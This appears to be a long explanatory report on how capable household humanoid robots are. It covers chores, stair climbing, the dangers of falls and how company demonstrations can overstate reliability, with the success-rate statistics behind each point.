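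Figure's dishwasher run is the kitchen result closest to a whole chore. In January, a walking humanoid unloaded the dishwasher, carried the dishes to the cabinets, reloaded the machine and started it again, completing 61 actions in four minutes (Ngo, 2026, *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*). The robot handled glasses, bowls and plates but not small cutlery, and it took less than twice as long as a person.

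Small errors accumulate here as they do in folding. A robot that gets 99 percent of its actions right would complete 61 in a row only about 54 percent of the time, unless it noticed and fixed its mistakes.

Robots have demonstrated only parts of the other chores. A humanoid trained by the Chinese company MindOn watered plants but spilled some of the water on the leaves and floor. Tesla's Optimus picked up a trash bag and dropped it in an outdoor bin set up inside a training warehouse, and a one-armed wheeled robot from Loki Robotics carried a trash bag out of a building by lift. Neither robot took the bag out of an indoor bin or tied it. Loki says its robots have worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months, with remote operators handling many of the unusual cases.

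Robots have also grilled meat, cooked shrimp and made an omelette. But when Rivière and Denain wrote, no general-purpose robot had made pasta or a salad, and no robot had learned a new recipe from a handful of demonstrations by building on recipes it already knew. Cooking is less forgiving than most chores because a robot that takes too long overcooks the food and can't undo the mistake.

### Homes the robots had never seen

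The most impressive results in unfamiliar homes come from Sunday Robotics, which makes a home robot called Memo. The company tested Memo, running a model called ACT-2, in homes where it had not been trained. Memo folded 778 of 785 garments successfully, or 99.1 percent, according to the trade website humanoid.guide. Some garments started inside out, in a pile or on the floor.

At that rate, about one in six baskets of 20 garments would contain at least one bad fold, which most households would accept. Sunday reported these numbers itself and decided what counted as a successful fold.

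Robots did much worse in a test of longer chores. *Robot Cleaning Service Gatsby Launches at $150 Per Clean* (Hart, 2026) reports that Figure's Helix 2.5 model completed 56 percent of its tasks across 30 unfamiliar homes in September 2026. It succeeded at making the bed 67 percent of the time and at tidying up toys 40 percent of the time. This is also a company result, but a company has little reason to exaggerate and still report a success rate as low as 56 percent.

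The two results are compatible. Folding one garment is a short job that ends in a known shape, and Sunday could concentrate on it. To tidy toys, a robot must find an unknown number of objects, grasp each one, work out where it belongs and walk there. Figure's robot failed at this more often than it succeeded, even though its predecessor's bedroom video looks flawless.

To prepare Memo for unfamiliar homes, Sunday has shipped thousands of sensor-equipped gloves to people who wear them while doing chores in their own homes, and it trains the robot on the recordings. Sunday says on its website that it is still working to make Memo's skills more reliable and general, so that they work in a customer's home from the start.

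Physical Intelligence used a similar strategy for π0.5, which it trained on data from around 104 homes. In homes outside that set, the robot tidied bedrooms and made beds almost as well as a model trained in the test homes, although it often needed more than one try. In a new home, π0.5's successor, π0.6, folded 50 items it had never handled.

Holson told Scientific American that each step towards this kind of generalisation seems to take about ten times as much data, which turns days of collection into weeks or months. Companies rarely say how much data they have. Live in the Future notes, for example, that Physical Intelligence doesn't disclose the size of the dataset behind its later π0.7 model. The largest public collection, Open X-Embodiment, has about a million recorded episodes from 22 types of robot.

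A new house is only one of the new conditions a robot can face. Rivière and Denain argue that a robot may adapt more easily to an unfamiliar kitchen than to a nearly full dishwasher or plates with dried food on them. They found no tests of such variations.

### Learning from one demonstration

If a robot could learn a chore by watching it once, much of this data collection would be unnecessary. In August 2026, two American companies announced models with something close to this ability. Generalist said on 20 August that its latest model could complete a new task after one human demonstration. Skild AI said soon afterwards that its S1 model could do the same from one video, for tasks up to ten minutes long.

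Generalist had already impressed roboticists in March at a conference run by the chipmaker Nvidia, where its two-armed robot took a phone out of its box and put it back. The company said it had only a few days to prepare and did no training in the exhibition hall. The robot's success in an unfamiliar hall was notable because robots in earlier demonstrations sometimes failed when the lighting changed.

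Generalist's chief executive, Pete Florence, told Understanding AI that his company has "basically" solved handling new backgrounds. He was less sure about new objects, giving the example of a robot that has learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip and is then given one with buckles.

The August claims matter for general-purpose capability because a household can't record 176 demonstrations for its new washing machine, but its owner could show a robot once how the machine works, as they would show a house guest. A demonstration goes beyond the simple voice or text instruction in Wang Xingxing's threshold, but few buyers would mind giving one.

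The announcements don't specify how often the robots succeed or how different the new tasks were from those in training. A robot that has packed a thousand kinds of boxes may need only one video to learn to pack another. That would be valuable, but it would be much stronger evidence of general-purpose capability if the same robot learned to turn a sock inside out from one video.

Robots already at work are far from general-purpose. Understanding AI's reporter watched a Galbot robot in a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse take about 40 seconds to move each box from a shelf to a delivery chute. Galbot says newer installations are twice as fast. The company had to train the robot to pick up each new product the warehouse stocked, which it says takes five minutes. A warehouse can easily spare that time.

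Robots also have trouble with longer jobs. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a memory system that lets its models handle tasks of more than ten minutes. The system compresses what the robot has seen into text and can cover about 15 minutes, which is long enough to fold several shirts but shorter than a wash cycle.

### Robots for sale and the people who operate them

Customers can now pay for a robot to clean their home. On 14 May 2026, the San Francisco company Gatsby launched a service that charges $150 to clean an apartment with a humanoid made by another company. Hart calls it the first consumer service of its kind in the United States. Euronews' *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (2026) covers a service that costs €26 an hour. Some people will pay for these services, but we can't tell from the price how much of the cleaning the robot does by itself. Experts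 who spoke to CBS News for *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (2026) expect wider adoption to take years.

The best-known home humanoid is NEO, from the Norwegian-American company 1X. It is 5 feet 6 inches tall, has a soft body, moves slowly and runs for four hours on a charge (Merritt, 2026, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*). Buyers can pay $20,000 or subscribe for $499 a month. 1X plans to put the first robots in American homes at the end of 2026, and at first remote operators will control them for some of the work (Mielnik, 2026, *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*). This has raised privacy concerns because the operators can see inside buyers' homes.

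In late October, the Russian technology magazine Computerra still described NEO as controlled by an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset. 1X is excluding families with young children from this year's trials, although it designed the robot to be light and yielding in case it falls.

Some competitors are cheaper. Weave began taking orders for Isaac 1 in July at $7,999 or $449 a month, according to PYMNTS's *Weave’s $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry* (2026). Sunday has invited families to apply for a trial of Memo this year. Rivière and Denain estimate that a robot able to fold laundry and clean with more than 90 percent reliability would find a large market even at about $20,000. Sunday's results exceed 90 percent for folding, while Figure's 56 percent across 30 homes is well below that level.

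Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away, but after seeing how quickly teams completed his first list, he changed his estimate to at least six. He expects reliability and safety to take up most of that time. He compares this to Waymo, the self-driving car company, which had cars driving on public roads in 2009 but didn't sell him a ride until 2024.

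## Can a robot that runs fast use the stairs in a house?

Cassie, the two-legged robot that ran five kilometres outdoors in 2021, also climbed stairs that year. In *Blind Bipedal Stair Traversal via Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning*, Siekmann, Green and colleagues (2021) trained some control policies for Cassie in simulation on level ground and others on random staircases, using the same reward formula, then tested both on a simulated flight of five steps. The policies trained on level ground almost never got up the stairs and only sometimes got down them.

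Both groups of policies controlled the same simulated legs and motors, but they had learned different gaits. The stair policies lifted each foot higher and brought it down more steeply. They also used about a fifth more energy per metre on level ground, so training a robot only for speed or economy on a track probably moves it away from the gait it needs for stairs.

Newer humanoids show a similar split. Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiking in the Wild*, trained a Unitree G1 to run at up to 2.5 metres per second over rough terrain, but the robot has to stop and switch to a separate policy to walk on stairs. The team found it hard to combine the skills in one policy, because training tended to settle on a single way of moving.

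Robots can be quick on stairs if engineers train them for it. In *FastStair* (2026), the full-size humanoid LimX Oli went up and down 15-centimetre steps at up to 1.5 metres per second. It also climbed 33 steps of 17 centimetres in 12 seconds at the Canton Tower in Guangzhou.

### Where the foot has to land

Building codes typically allow steps 10 to 21 centimetres high and 24 to 30 centimetres deep, according to Siekmann and colleagues. The G1's foot is 21 centimetres long. On a tread 25 centimetres deep, the whole foot fits only if it lands within two centimetres of centre. On a 22-centimetre tread, the margin is half a centimetre.

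Robots let part of the foot hang over the edge of the step. In simulation, Zhu and colleagues' policy placed 77 percent of the sole on the step going up and 67 percent going down.

*Mind Your Steps* (2026) tested a controller that aims each foot at a chosen spot, with 100 runs on each staircase. On treads 30 centimetres deep, it completed every run when the steps were 4 centimetres high, 76 percent at 10 centimetres and 12 percent at 13 centimetres, which is a low step for a house. Over the same range, the average error in foot placement grew from under 4 centimetres to nearly 11. In most failed runs on the highest steps, the foot hit the riser, the vertical face of the step. Loss of balance caused far fewer falls.

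### Climbing by feel

A blind policy has no camera or laser scanner. It senses only the robot's joints and the tilt and rotation of its body. Siekmann and colleagues' policy climbs stairs like this:

1. It lifts each foot high enough to clear a step, even on level ground, because it can't detect where the stairs begin.
2. It brings the foot down steeply. While the foot is low enough to hit a riser, it moves forward only 14 centimetres, which probably keeps the toe from striking hard.
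3. The foot lands earlier or later than it would on level ground, and this shows up in the joint readings.
4. The leg pushes harder to raise the body onto a higher step, or more gently to lower it onto a lower one.
5. A network with memory uses the recent contacts to choose the next movements. Policies without memory trained on the same stairs but never became good at climbing them.

Cassie climbed a real outdoor staircase in 8 of 10 attempts and descended it in all 10. In simulation, the policy failed more often at low and high speeds. At low speeds, the robot may have lacked the momentum to recover from a badly placed foot. The policy failed much more often on slatted stairs, which have no solid face for the foot to touch, and training on them didn't solve the problem.

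*StairMaster* (2026), a study of four-legged robots, explains that a blind robot on open stairs can't adjust its body and legs early enough, so it risks stepping into a gap. Blind robots also bump into the steps a lot as they climb. In *Legged Locomotion in Challenging Terrains using Egocentric Vision* (2022), a small four-legged robot dislocated a leg while walking downstairs blind.

### Climbing by sight

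A perceptive policy also receives measurements of the ground ahead. Some robots use a depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in view. Others use lidar, a laser scanner, and combine its scans into a height map, which is a grid of ground heights around the robot.

*PILOT* (Cui, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses lidar on a G1. Software estimates the robot's position and updates the height map ten times a second. The policy reads the map at 121 points, ten centimetres apart. An attention mechanism gives more weight to the points most relevant to the robot's current pose, such as possible footholds. The policy sends a target angle to every joint fifty times a second. When the team replaced the attention mechanism with a simpler network in simulation, the robot stumbled about ten times as often.

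Zhu and colleagues' policy turns depth images directly into joint targets, without building a map. The images are only 32 by 18 pixels and arrive up to 60 times a second. This lets the robot react faster, but the camera captures only what is in front of it. A lidar map can retain ground the robot has already passed, but it takes time to build and depends on an accurate estimate of the robot's position.

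Two other papers also count attempts on real stairs by robots with depth cameras. *STEP* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested the Noetix E1 humanoid, and *RPL* (Zhang, Seo and colleagues, 2026) tested a G1 with one camera at the front and another at the back.

| Study | Sensing | Task | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siekmann and colleagues | Blind | Outdoor staircase | Up 8 of 10, down 10 of 10 |
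| Zhu and colleagues | Depth camera | Staircase | Up 10 of 10, down 10 of 10 |
| Lyu and colleagues | Depth camera | Steps 20 cm high | 20 of 20 |
| Lyu and colleagues | Depth camera | Steps 15 cm high, backwards, up then down | 20 of 20 |
| Cui and colleagues | Lidar | Up with a bag of about 1 kg, down without it | 5 of 5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Two depth cameras | 50 m course: slope, 20 cm steps, stepping stones | 3 of 5 |
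| Zhang and colleagues | Two depth cameras | The same course with a 2 kg load | 3 of 5 |

These are good results, and the steps in Lyu and colleagues' first test were as high as those in many houses. An attempt counted as a success only if the robot also finished standing still, which the sprinters in Beijing could not do.

But 20 successes in a row don't show that a robot can reliably use the stairs in a house. A policy that succeeds 86 percent of the time would complete 20 in a row about 5 percent of the time. Even with a 99 percent success rate, a robot that used the stairs ten times a day would fail about once every ten days, usually by falling.

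A person also steered most of the robots, including Zhu and colleagues'. To use the stairs in a house, a robot would also have to find them, line up with them and decide whether they are clear.

### Slipping off the edge

Training normally rewards saving energy, which leads robots to take short steps and land on the nearest edge of the stair. Zhu and colleagues penalized this when training their main policy. They also tested a second policy, trained the same way but without the penalty.

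The penalty covers a set of points inside each foot:

penalty = sum over all points of d × (v + 0.001)

Here d is how far a point has entered the zone around an edge, and v is the point's speed. The robot therefore gets a larger penalty for scraping an edge quickly than for touching it slowly.

In simulation, both policies completed almost 100 percent of their runs. On the real robot, the policy without the penalty got up the stairs in 8 of 10 attempts and down in 6 of 10, while the one with the penalty succeeded every time. The simulator understated the risk of placing a foot half off a step. Even with the penalty, the robot has limited ability to recover from a mistake, and the team tested it only where nothing else was moving.

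Zhang and colleagues' robot completed 6 of 10 runs, but only one of the four failures happened on the stairs, so the overall success rate understates how well it climbed them. In the stair failure, a foot landed near the side edge of the 1.2-metre-wide staircase. Two other runs failed on the stepping stones.

The policy had trained on wider staircases, so to prepare it for narrow ones, the team covered the sides of the simulated depth images with random noise to make it rely on the middle. With this step, the policy completed a simulated course with narrow stairs in all 10 runs forwards and all 10 backwards, compared with 2 of 10 forwards and none backwards without it.

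### Descent, turns, clutter and people

Going down stairs is harder in some ways than going up. On the way up, a foot that swings too low hits the riser, and the robot can locate the step from that contact. On the way down, the foot touches nothing until it has dropped the full height of the step.

Lyu and colleagues tested this in simulation by freezing the camera image while the robot kept moving. With a frozen image, the robot got up every staircase but got down only 84.5 percent of the time, and it never crossed gaps or stepping stones. Their robot's backward climb tested the same ability, because the steps behind it were out of the camera's view. In one sequence, the first foot struck a step and the later footfalls were clean.

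On a turning staircase, the treads are narrower on the inside, and a forward-facing camera can't see the step under the robot's body. *Gait-Adaptive Perceptive Humanoid Locomotion with Real-Time Under-Base Terrain Reconstruction* (2025) uses a second neural network to fill in the hidden ground. With this method, the humanoid robot Oli turned on a spiral staircase unlike any in its training, climbed stairs sideways and went down them backwards.

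Houses also have things lying on the stairs. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What the Elevation Map Cannot See*, put a box, a bottle, a phone and a water spill on the floor in front of a humanoid. The box stood out in the lidar height map, but the bottle looked like noise, and the phone and the water didn't show up. All four were visible in an ordinary colour image. A policy that uses only a height map could therefore step on a phone or a wet tread, even if it places its feet perfectly.

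A height map can also miss people, because it takes time to add anything that moves. In *VB-Com* (Ren, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a person walked quickly towards a G1, and the lidar map did not show the person until the two collided.

The team's remedy combines a perceptive policy with a blind one. Using only the joint and body sensors, two small networks estimate how much reward each policy would earn over the next few moments. When the estimates drop sharply, as they do in a collision, the blind policy takes over until the robot is steady again.

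In simulation, on gaps, hurdles and obstacles rather than stairs, the combination reached 85 percent of its goals when the map was pure noise, while the perceptive policy alone reached 49 percent. The blind policy did about as well as the combination but collided more often than the combination did with a clean map. Because the blind policy reacts only after a collision, it could hit a child on the stairs before responding.

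### Carrying something upstairs

Carrying a load changes what the robot can see and how it balances. In *KPI* (2026), a humanoid carried a box between two tables, and the box blocked its view of the area below. A person carrying a laundry basket on the stairs has the same problem but can feel for each step with a foot and hold the banister.

The effect on balance is easy to estimate. If a 35-kilogram robot holds a 2-kilogram load 30 centimetres in front of its centre of mass, the combined centre moves forward by

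(2 × 0.30) / (35 + 2) = 0.016 metres

or 1.6 centimetres. A 5-kilogram basket held 35 centimetres in front moves it about 4.4 centimetres, which is a lot for a foot 21 centimetres long. The robot has to lean back to compensate.

Cui and colleagues' robot squatted to pick up a bag containing two water bottles, carried it up a staircase and set it down. It then turned and came back down without the bag. It did this in all five attempts, but an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled it throughout. Zhang and colleagues' robot carried its 2-kilogram load on a hook. In the one failure caused by the load, the bag swung and moved the centre of mass further than it had moved in training.

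These loads are light partly because the robot is small. The G1 EDU can carry 3 kilograms per arm, according to *Learning a Whole-Body Pivot-Walking Gait for Heavy-Box Transport with a Humanoid* (2026). The researchers trained it to move a 14.9-kilogram box, too heavy for it to lift, by rocking the box across the floor from corner to corner. Doing this on a stair landing would probably be unsafe.

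### When a legged robot falls

A humanoid falls if its motors stop, because they constantly correct its balance. An empty battery, an overheated motor or a hidden defect can cause this. Understanding AI describes some Agility robots that had worked in the field for a while before one leg began to fail whenever they crouched. A circuit board in the leg had been bending over time, and crouching pulled a cable loose. Straightening the leg pushed the cable back in. The fault appeared only after thousands of steps, so a test of 20 climbs would not have revealed it.

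The energy of a fall depends strongly on size. It is roughly

E = m g h

where m is the robot's mass, g is 9.81 metres per second squared, and h is the height of its centre of mass, about half its full height. If engineers double every length of a robot, its volume and mass increase eightfold and its centre of mass has twice as far to fall. The fall then has 16 times the energy. In general, the energy grows with the fourth power of height for robots of the same shape.

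A robot about the size of a G1, 1.3 metres tall and weighing 35 kilograms, releases about 220 joules when it falls (35 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.65 m). The same body enlarged to 1.65 metres would weigh about 72 kilograms and release about 580 joules. Oli is 1.65 metres tall but slimmer than an enlarged G1, so it weighs only 55 kilograms and releases about 445 joules, still twice as much as the smaller robot. If Oli toppled over stiffly, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second, or 25 kilometres an hour.

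A robot's fall is more dangerous on stairs than on a level floor. A flight of 13 steps, each 17 centimetres high, adds 2.2 metres to the drop and nearly 1,200 joules to the energy of the fall, and the robot could hit anyone climbing behind it.

Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size walking robot, and argues that the fall is only part of the danger. When a robot starts to lose its balance, its motors put a lot of energy into the legs to keep it upright. If that works, the legs push the extra energy into the ground within a few tenths of a second. If it fails, the legs are moving fast with nothing to push against, and can hit whatever is nearby. Brooks was too close to one of Agility's robots when it fell a few years ago, and has not gone near a walking one since.

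Brooks estimates that a robot twice as tall needs eight times the energy, because he counts only the extra mass. Including the longer fall raises the estimate and makes his case stronger. His claim that learned policies depend on very stiff robots is weaker, since BeyondMimic deliberately kept the joints soft. But soft joints don't remove the energy from a leg that is already swinging.

On a typical staircase, nobody could follow the advice to stay three metres from the robot without leaving the stairs. A robot that needs this much space would have to wait until the whole flight was empty, and people would have to stay off the stairs until it had finished.

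### Making falls less dangerous

Engineers have several ways to reduce the risk:

- **A lighter, softer body.** 1X chose this approach for NEO. Less mass means less energy in a fall, and a yielding body softens the blow.
- **Controlled falling.** A robot that tips over takes about a second to reach the floor, long enough to fold its legs or turn away from a person. This requires working motors, so it can't help when the power fails. A reader of Brooks's essay suggested cutting the motors in a fall so that the legs don't thrash. Brooks replied that the limbs would still be moving, "like an axe falling on you".
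- **Slowing down near people.** Agility plans to have its robots slow or stop when someone comes close. A robot that stops halfway up a staircase still has to balance there.
- **Enclosures.** Agility currently keeps its working robots in fenced areas away from people. This is practical in a warehouse but defeats the purpose of a robot in a home.

Factories normally make a robot arm safe by stopping it and cutting its power. That doesn't work for a robot that falls over without power, so it needs different safety rules. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has been writing them as ISO 25785-1, which was still a draft in 2025 and covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. In a comment on Brooks's essay, a reader who appears to work at Agility said that industrial standards were being extended to humanoids, and gave 24 months as a conservative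 estimate for a robot that can safely leave its enclosure. Brooks was sceptical of the timeline. Because the standard covers industrial robots, it won't settle whether a humanoid is safe on a family's stairs, even when it is finished.

### Legs or wheels

A robot on a wide wheeled base stays upright when its power fails. Wheels are also cheaper to engineer and manufacture, and several of the robots that did chores at the Beijing Games used them. But wheeled robots can't climb stairs or cross uneven ground, as Understanding AI points out.

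Some robots have a wheel at the end of each leg. In *Reinforcement Learning for Blind Stair Climbing with Legged and Wheeled-Legged Robots* (2024), a two-wheeled robot called Ascento climbed 15-centimetre steps without cameras. It drove one wheel into the step, detected the step from its joint readings, lifted that leg onto it and brought the other leg up behind. *CTBC* (2025) reports blind stair climbing by two robots of this kind, weighing 20 and 65 kilograms. But a robot that balances on two wheels falls when its power fails, so it lacks the main safety advantage of a wheeled base.

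A wheeled base is the better choice today for a home on one floor. In a house with stairs, the owner could carry the laundry basket up to a wheeled robot and let it fold the clothes, which takes much longer than the climb. Legs become worth the risk when the robot has to work on several floors without help, or when the only entrance is up a flight of steps.

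## What can a successful demonstration leave out?

Most people have seen household robots only in company videos and at staged events. A successful demonstration proves that the robot can do the task under some conditions, but viewers usually can't see what they were. Seven such conditions come up often, and any one of them can make a robot look more capable than it is.

### A person at the controls

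In October 2024, Tesla's Optimus humanoids walked among the guests at a company event and served them drinks. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said Optimus would "basically do anything you want", such as mowing the lawn or walking the dog. Within a week, Optimus engineer Milan Kovac acknowledged that people had assisted the robots "to some extent", according to Axios' *Tesla Optimus humanoid robot needed human help at AI event* (2024).

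At Tesla's Robotaxi event, people helped the Optimus robots mostly with manipulation. Notebookcheck's *Tesla confirms Optimus bots at Robotaxi event were human-assisted* reports that the robots walked and danced on their own, while people helped with harder tasks such as pouring beer. Business Standard's *How Tesla's robots delivered drinks and smiles, but were 'not machines'* reports that an engineer told one guest that AI controlled the walking. Tesla's software could move a humanoid through a crowd, but the company relied on people to help the robots serve drinks.

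Tesla did not advertise that humans were assisting its Optimus robots, although a voice from one robot told guests, "Today, I'm assisted by a human". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports the quotation in *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* and also describes a fall in Miami in December 2025. An Optimus handing out water knocked over some bottles, raised both hands to its head and toppled backwards. Some viewers guessed that the robot was copying an operator who had just taken off a headset. Tesla did not respond to questions, so the cause is unknown.

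A remotely controlled demonstration still shows what the hardware can do. If a person can pour a beer with the robot's hands, the hands are good enough for that task and only the policy is missing. Viewers are misled if they assume the robot is working alone, and many videos don't make clear whether it is. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) looked at ten videos from six humanoid makers in October. Three, all from Figure, came with a statement that the robot was autonomous, one had partial labels, five had none, and one could not be checked. This is a small sample from a minor site, and a missing label doesn't prove that a person was in control.

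### Chosen takes

In 2021, two of Boston Dynamics' Atlas humanoids completed a parkour course on film and finished with synchronised backflips. The company said that during filming Atlas got one move, a vault over a balance beam, right only about half of the time. On the other runs it cleared the beam but then lost its balance and fell backwards.

Suppose a robot succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and a team films n independent attempts. All of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one good take is

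P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A robot that succeeds 30 percent of the time has about a 97 percent chance of at least one success in ten attempts (1 − 0.7^10). Even a robot that succeeds 5 percent of the time has a 40 percent chance in ten attempts and a 92 percent chance in fifty. At the 52 percent success rate that Physical Intelligence reported for Holson's tasks, the chance is 77 percent in two attempts.

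A robot that succeeds 95 percent of the time would almost certainly produce a good take in ten attempts, but it is only about 1.03 times as likely to do so as a robot that succeeds 30 percent of the time. If viewers knew that the team had filmed a single attempt, the ratio would be 0.95 / 0.30, or about 3.2, which is still modest evidence that the robot is the more reliable one.

Long uncut videos are much better evidence because they include the failures. Rivière and Denain single out an hour-long uncut video of a Figure humanoid turning packages on a conveyor belt so that a scanner could read them. The robot handled about 95 percent of the packages correctly, sometimes struggled before recovering, and took about four times as long as a person would.

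### Sped-up video

Companies often speed up their footage. Rivière and Denain found videos of bedroom tidying that ran at up to ten times normal speed. In a Skild AI video of a robot putting earphones into a case, the playback speed varies, so they could only estimate that the robot was at least three times slower than a person.

Figure's Helix 2.5 robot took more than five minutes to fold four towels, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's footage. Played at ten times normal speed, a video of the same work would last about half a minute and make the robot look quick.

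Fast playback also hides hesitation. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) compares two successful attempts to push a bowl across a table. In one, the robot touched the bowl almost at once and finished in 4 seconds. In the other, its hand moved back and forth above the bowl and the task took 15 seconds. The extra time may not bother an owner who is out at work, but the hesitation suggests that the policy was close to failing.

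### Familiar objects, rooms and lighting

Kress-Gazit and colleagues trained two robot arms to fold a T-shirt. From four chosen starting positions, one policy succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts. After someone reorganised the laboratory, the same policy failed all 8 attempts from the same positions. If its success rate had still been 65 percent, the chance of eight failures in a row would have been 0.35^8, or about one in 4,400.

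The shirt's starting position mattered too. Both policies the team compared always succeeded from three of five positions and mostly failed from another. A video of attempts from any one of those three positions would have shown no failures. Changes to the surroundings can also make a policy fail. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026) describes robot policies that stop working when someone puts a mirror in the scene.

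Preparing for a known place is ordinary engineering, as it was on the mapped half-marathon course. *Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid* (Inami, Sato and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Tokyo team prepared a Unitree G1 for the World Humanoid Robot Games. The team built a simulated replica of the Beijing track, used images of it to train the software that finds the lane lines, and adjusted the camera's exposure on site. In the 400-metre semifinal, the robot still veered diagonally across its lane and fell after about five seconds. The team suspects that a fall that morning had bent the camera mount, but could not confirm it.

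### Training on that one task

A video of a robot using a key may not show that it can use keys in general. Rivière and Denain noticed that Physical Intelligence's robot turned its key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole. They infer that the company had trained it on those particular locks.

The term "zero-shot" can also mislead, because it suggests that a robot had no practice at all. Figure used it for Helix 2.5's work in 30 unfamiliar homes. As 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* explains, the homes, toys, towels and bedding were new to the robot, but Figure had already trained it in other places to tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels. The test therefore measured whether the robot could do familiar chores in new homes with new objects, not whether it could do a new chore, such as descaling a kettle.

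### People ready to reset the robot

Between attempts, someone usually has to crumple the shirt again, put the objects back, stand the robot up or, as with BeyondMimic's goal celebrations, restart the controller. Viewers don't see this work, which also ensures that each attempt starts from a situation the robot has practised. In a home, each job starts from whatever state the previous one left.

Figure describes its four-minute dishwasher run, in *Introducing Helix 02*, as having no resets and no human intervention. More companies should publish this information, though four minutes is too short to show how often the robot needs help. Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, uses a measure that does:

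time between failures = average time spent per job / share of jobs that fail

A clip of a robot's successful jobs can leave out how often it fails. If the robot spends a minute on each job and fails one in ten, it needs help about every ten minutes.

### Short running time

Heat can stop a legged robot long before its battery is empty. *TWIST* (Ze, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that lets a person control a G1 robot's whole body by moving their own. The robot performed well, but its motors tended to overheat after 5 to 10 minutes of continuous use, and the team had to let it cool between tests. Crouching was especially hard on the motors because the knees need constant torque to hold the position.

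The G1 has improved since then. Reyk Knuhtsen of the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited in Understanding AI, says that a year or two ago a G1 could carry a light box for about five minutes before resting for 30 to 60 minutes, and that it can now work for 5 to 15 minutes before resting for 10. That raises the share of time it spends working from about a tenth to between a third and three-fifths. Other humanoids may do better, since Unitree keeps its prices down partly by using cheaper components.

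Heat also limited the G1 that Inami and colleagues entered in the Games. In early tests, its protection system cut the motors after about 50 metres of running, and the robot fell. At the pace it later ran in the 100 metres, 50 metres takes about 12 seconds, which is longer than many video clips. The team then trained the policy to use less hip torque, added metal plates to carry heat away, and wrote software to slow the robot when it got too hot. In the 1,500 metres, they capped the speed at 4 metres per second. The motor electronics peaked at 119°C, one degree below the software's threshold for slowing the robot. The robot came seventh, and only seven of the 35 entrants finished.

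Better training can sometimes keep overheating from limiting how long a robot can walk. Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026), in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, tested a four-legged robot walking with a 5-kilogram load. It overheated after 19 minutes with an ordinary learned policy, but a policy trained to keep the motors cool let it walk for 174 minutes, until the battery ran out. A humanoid has only two legs to share the load, so its gain might be smaller.

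### What 20 successes out of 20 prove

Suppose a company avoids all of these problems and reports every attempt, with 20 successes in 20 trials. As with the stair-climbing robots, the true success rate, p, could still be well below 100 percent. The usual lower bound is the value of p at which 20 independent successes in a row would have had only a 5 percent chance:

p^20 = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.86

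With 95 percent confidence, the success rate is therefore at least 86 percent. *Physical AI* gives 83.2 percent because it uses a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5 percent chance of error at each end instead of 5 percent at one. For the robot that carried a bag upstairs in all five attempts, the one-sided bound is 55 percent. For a single success in a single attempt, it is 5 percent. Establishing a success rate of at least 99 percent would take 299 successes in a row.

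When some trials fail, an approximate 95 percent interval for the success rate is

p ± 1.96 × √( p (1 − p) / n )

where p is now the observed rate and n is the number of trials. Near 50 percent, this gives about 30 percentage points either way for 10 trials and 10 points for 100, as *RoboLab* (2026) notes. (The approximation breaks down for rates close to 0 or 100 percent.) Figure's 56 percent came from 237 successes in 420 trials, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). The formula puts the true rate between about 52 and 61 percent.

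That interval is probably too narrow, because the 420 trials took place in only 30 homes. Trials in the same home share its lighting, floors and furniture, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Trials in the same run are also related. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated benchmark in which a robot does one factory job after another without resets, recommends counting whole runs, because each job depends on the state the earlier ones left.

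Comparing two robots takes even more trials. *Physical AI* calculates that reliably telling a 60 percent success rate from a 70 percent one requires about 356 trials of each policy. Arkhangelskiy surveyed 13 recent papers on vision-language-action models and found that they typically used 10 to 20 trials per condition and that none reported confidence intervals.

### Chains of steps

Small errors accumulate over the steps of a chore such as folding a shirt. If each of 20 steps succeeds 95 percent of the time, the whole chore succeeds about 36 percent of the time (0.95^20). If each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, the chore succeeds about 82 percent of the time. Ben Stephens, who led the control software for Atlas, described the same problem in the parkour routine. The robots jumped, vaulted and flipped for almost 90 seconds, and each move had a small chance of failure.

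These figures assume that nobody retries a failed step, so a robot that can recover does much better. Let r be the share of failures that the robot notices and that leave it able to try again. With one retry allowed, the chance of completing a step is

q = p + (1 − p) × r × p

A robot that completes each step of a 20-step chore 95 percent of the time finishes the whole chore 36 percent of the time. If it notices half of its failures and can retry those steps once, it finishes 59 percent of the time. If it can do this for every failure, it finishes 95 percent of the time. Learning to recover can therefore help more than raising the success rate of each step from 95 to 99 percent, which would let the robot finish 82 percent of the time.

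The value of r depends heavily on the chore. A robot that drops a toy can pick it up and try again, but it can't do that with a glass that smashes. While tidying a living room, Figure's Helix 2.5 robot missed its last object and tried again from another angle. Figure prepared an earlier model for this kind of situation. When it selected demonstrations of package handling, it excluded the failed ones but deliberately kept those in which the person corrected a mistake, according to *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics*.

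A robot that misses a grasp will probably miss again if it repeats the same grasp in the same position, so the formula overstates the benefit of an identical retry. The failures in the main calculation may not be independent either. If the robot fails every step in one home out of twenty and none in the others, each step succeeds 95 percent of the time, and so does the whole chore.

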